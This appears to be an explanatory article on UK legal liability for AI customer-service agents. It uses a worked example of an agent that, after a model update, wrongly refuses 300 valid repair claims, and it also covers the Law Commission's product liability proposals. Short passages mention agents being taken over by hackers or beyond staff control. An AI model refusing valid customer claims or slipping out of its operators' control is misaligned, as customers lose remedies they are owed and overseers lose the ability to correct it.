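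Getting the money is the difficult part. The customer can sue in the small claims court, but few people do that over an £80 coat. She can ask her bank to reverse the card payment under the card company's rules. A stronger legal right against credit card companies covers only items costing more than £100. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) notes the start of a new regime for alternative dispute resolution, in which an independent body settles complaints out of court. Most shops can choose whether to take part, whereas a borrower wrongly refused a loan can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

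The 300 affected customers cannot easily act together either. UK law lets one person claim on behalf of a group whose members haven't signed up, but only in competition cases. If the refusal was also a significant automated decision and the shop ignored a request for human review, the customer could claim compensation under data protection law, including for distress. This would not help customers who believed the agent and so never asked for a review.

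### What the shop can recover from its supplier

The retailer's claim is much less certain than its customer's, and smaller than it might expect. The retailer already owed the 300 repairs, so it can claim only for the extra costs the update caused.

| Cost to the retailer | Amount | Can it claim this from the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 lining repairs at £25 each | £7,500 | No, because it owed them anyway |
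| Checking the month's 6,300 refusals, 525 hours at £18 | £9,450 | Possibly |
| £20 to each wronged customer for the delay | £6,000 | Possibly |
| A fine from the CMA | Depends on the case | Probably not |

English courts are reluctant to let a business pass on a penalty for its own breach. In 2010 the Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket Safeway from recovering a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed for the offence. That leaves the retailer with a possible claim of £15,450.

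Whether the software company owes this sum depends first on the contract. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) treats warranties, indemnities and liability caps as decisive in most disputes between businesses and their suppliers. A warranty is a promise about the service, and breaking it gives the customer a claim for damages. Many software contracts promise 99.9% availability, but that doesn't help the retailer here, because the agent was available all month and giving wrong answers. If the contract capped liability at £10,000, the retailer would be £5,450 short even if it won.

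A more useful warranty would require the agent to pass 300 agreed tests after every update. If it failed, the breach would be easy to show. But a small shop may not be able to get such a term. Bishop, Richards-Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *New tech, old law*, observe that AI vendors are reluctant to accept liability for what happens when others use their products. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* cites research on how unequal the negotiations are by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. If English law governs the contract, a court can strike out an unreasonable exclusion of liability in a supplier's standard terms, but the shop may not have that protection under Californian law.

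The software company has a similar problem with the model's provider. It might have to pay the retailer £10,000 but be able to recover only £2,000 under its contract with the provider. A&O Shearman call companies in this position the "squeezed middle".

### Suing the company that updated the model

The retailer has no contract with the model's provider, so it would have to sue in negligence. It would need to prove that the provider owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused a foreseeable loss. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on responsibility for preventing them.

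*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the statement Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UKJT, says a provider of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. But Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes it as finding liability "highly likely" for a developer, a deployer or both when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* also links greater autonomy to greater liability for the developer. Wrongly refusing a refund is a foreseeable failure for an agent built to handle refunds, but it would be easier to hold the company that built the agent liable than the one that trained the underlying model.

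Releasing updates may help to create a duty to users. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks a company is more likely to have taken on responsibility for users if it has previously released updates to protect them from harm. A&O Shearman finds this somewhat surprising, because it could discourage companies from fixing their software, but adds that the risk of claims over known faults left unfixed should outweigh that effect. The update in this example was probably meant to improve the model generally, so the argument that the company had taken on responsibility would be weaker.

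The retailer would also have to prove that the update caused the refusals. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened without the update. The best evidence would come from running the same 300 claims through the old and new versions, which the retailer can't do if the provider has withdrawn the old one. According to A&O Shearman, a court could draw conclusions against a company whose failure to keep records created the uncertainty. Courts have sometimes relaxed the test where science could not establish the cause, but only in personal injury cases.

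A provider would then ask why the retailer took 30 days to notice. If the retailer ignored warnings or failed to step in when the errors began, a court could reduce its damages. A retailer that follows the CMA's advice on monitoring therefore also protects its claim against the provider.

The UKJT's statement is persuasive but not binding, and hardly any English cases have tested it. With £15,450 at stake and a large provider on the other side, the retailer would probably spend more on lawyers than it could hope to recover.

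### The Law Commission's proposals

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, people harmed by a defective product have to prove only that it was defective and caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. The Act covers death, personal injury and certain damage to private property. The UKJT thinks it generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a car, so the Act is unlikely to cover an agent that a shop uses over the internet.

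The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, has called the Act "no longer fit for purpose", as Wiggin's *Product liability* notes. On 8 October 2026 it published proposals to extend the Act. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the new definition of a product would cover software and AI systems, including those supplied only online. The proposals would also let consumers claim for destroyed or corrupted data and create a new framework for psychiatric harm. Online marketplaces and some other companies in the supply chain could become liable alongside the producer.

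Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that she can safely tumble dry a heated gilet with its battery inside, and the battery catches fire and damages her kitchen. At present she would probably have to show that somebody was negligent or in breach of contract. If Parliament adopted the proposals, she could claim against the agent's producer by proving that the agent was defective and that its advice led to the fire.

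Proving the defect could be very hard for someone who can't inspect the model. The Law Commission therefore proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The court would assume that the agent was defective unless the producer proved otherwise, perhaps with test results and logs. The Commission also proposes a way for the parties to share the risk in such cases.

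The presumption doesn't settle what counts as a defect in an agent. A kettle that gives electric shocks is plainly defective, but the gilet agent is harder to classify. It may give the right advice 9,999 times out of 10,000, and might be safer than a human adviser, yet still cause the fire. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that AI products exhibit "behavior", while the traditional test for a defect looks at a product's fixed condition. The law judges people's behaviour by asking whether they took reasonable care, and it has no such standard for products.

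Frequent updates also complicate the time limit on claims, which generally expire ten years after the producer supplied the product. The Law Commission would restart that period when the producer substantially modifies the product, and allow 25 years for harm that stays hidden. A new model might count as a substantial modification, but an extra line in the instructions probably wouldn't. Producers would also keep their existing defences, with some changes for digital products. One protects them if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a provider might well use it for an AI model that passed every known test.

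The proposals wouldn't help the customer with the torn lining. They expand the kinds of product and damage that the Act covers, but losing money because an agent refused a valid claim is neither injury nor damage to property or data. The retailer couldn't use them to recover its £15,450 either. The limit exists because financial losses can spread through an economy without an obvious end, and contracts normally deal with them, but customers lose only money from most mistakes by a customer-service agent.

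The reform is also some way off. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. Parliament would then still have to legislate.

The EU has moved faster. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that a new directive extends product liability to software, updates and AI. Member states must apply it by December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that. It too excludes purely financial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims, but later withdrew it. Mozilla (2025) points out that the withdrawal leaves businesses and consumers with different rules in 27 countries.

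### Losing control of an agent under the cyber security bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a clause on losing oversight or control of an AI agent. It will rarely apply to customer service, because the bill covers the security of essential services and the digital companies that support them, such as energy networks, hospitals, data centres and large IT contractors. A shop that sells its own clothes online is not covered, though the company that supplies the shop's agent might be if it is a large cloud provider.

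The clause also addresses a different failure, loss of control, such as when hackers take over an agent or staff can't stop it. An agent that turns down valid claims because the shop gave it incomplete instructions is still under the shop's control.

Ministers are separately considering liability for insecure technology. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 budget promised a consultation next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's review. The consultation could eventually help a shop whose agent paid out thousands of fraudulent refunds after an attack. The pledge is a single bullet point that doesn't specify whether the government is considering compensation claims, new duties on software companies or both.

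### The case for relying on general duties

The CMA does not favour sweeping new rules, which it thinks could be "heavy-handed", according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) likewise calls the existing consumer and competition regimes a strong framework, because they apply whether customers deal with people or with AI.

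General duties have worked well as technology has changed. The ban on misleading customers applied to letters and phone calls, then to websites and chatbots, and now applies to agents that can close a case on their own. If legislators had written a detailed chatbot law in 2023, it might have covered what chatbots write but not what agents do. Colorado replaced its broad AI law before it took effect.

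Precise limits can also leave customers worse off. If a rule allowed agents to get 0.5% of decisions wrong, the retailer could refuse ten valid claims a day and say it had complied. Under the general duty, it owes each of those ten customers a remedy.

Many firms want the same approach, according to the DRCF's (2026) April summary of what companies told the four UK regulators about agents. They asked regulators to set duties that fit the risk, based on what a system does and how much autonomy it has, rather than write a single rulebook for everything that counts as "agentic". One participant, Salesforce, called for a "pro-innovation, interoperable framework". Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has an obvious interest in light rules. But the argument for matching duties to risk is sound, because an agent that answers delivery queries doesn't need the same controls as one that decides on loans.

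### The case for new rules

Critics can accept that general duties cover the torn lining and still doubt that those duties will get the lining repaired. No court has decided what the CMA's "regularly" and "quickly" require, so a cautious shop may spend more than it needs to while a careless competitor reads only 20 conversations a month. New rules could set minimum steps without permitting errors. The EU has done this for high-risk systems by requiring deployers to keep logs for at least six months, a rule that doesn't depend on how the model works.

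The vagueness is more serious because, as the DRCF's chief executive, Kate Jones, put it, "agents operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed". The firms suggested releasing new abilities in stages and monitoring them in real time. Shops can already do that voluntarily, but those that do bear costs that their competitors avoid.

A second complaint is about the number of regulators. Suppose a customer asks for a late refund on a coat because she was in hospital, and the agent instead offers her a loan to buy a replacement. The CMA would deal with the refund, the ICO with the health information and the FCA with the loan. Companies asked the DRCF for consistent standards across the whole customer journey. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the law as "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates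 AI regulation. The DRCF brings four of the regulators together, but it can't give a shop one binding answer.

Small firms find this hardest. The DRCF heard that sole traders and start-ups in particular need clearer guidance on data protection. The same testing also takes up a larger share of a small shop's resources. If 1,000 shops each spend 40 hours testing the same ready-made agent, they use 40,000 hours in total. The agent's supplier could do most of that work once, in perhaps 400 hours, and share the results. Each shop would still have to test how the agent handles the shop's own returns policy, but not whether the agent gives in to polite requests.

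The committee's strongest criticism of this division of work is that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to find or prevent the risks. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers. Much of the committee's evidence concerns deepfakes, prisons, policing and employment, where the harm is usually worse than a lost refund, but its point about who can prevent a fault still applies to a shop that can't inspect how its agent works.

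techUK, the technology industry's trade body, shares part of this concern. In a piece carried by Wired-Gov in May 2026, it says companies are using contract and negligence law to manage risks that neither was designed for. It reports growing support for basic supplier checks that firms of any size can carry out, and for certifying individual products. A certificate could save a small shop a lot of work, though it would need to lapse when the supplier changes the model.

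The government has also conceded some of the case that existing law is not enough. Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation* reports that, in the early findings of its review of liability, the government says gaps in the law make it hard to hold AI developers to account. The government also says business users may be taking on risks they don't fully understand, which is slowing AI adoption. This weakens the argument that leaving the law alone is better for growth.

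The law does protect a customer who is wrongly refused a repair, because the shop owes her the same repair whether a person or an AI agent refused it. An Ada Lovelace Institute study therefore goes too far in finding that the law in England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, as reported in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. The protection fails later, when the customer doesn't know that she was wronged or decides that £80 isn't worth a court case.

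The evidence therefore supports a few specific duties better than it supports a general AI law. One duty could require shops to look for everyone affected by a known fault and repay them, as lenders already must under the Consumer Duty. Another could require providers to announce changes to a model and keep the old version available for a month. The retailer could then have run its 300 tests on the new version before any customer with a torn lining used it.
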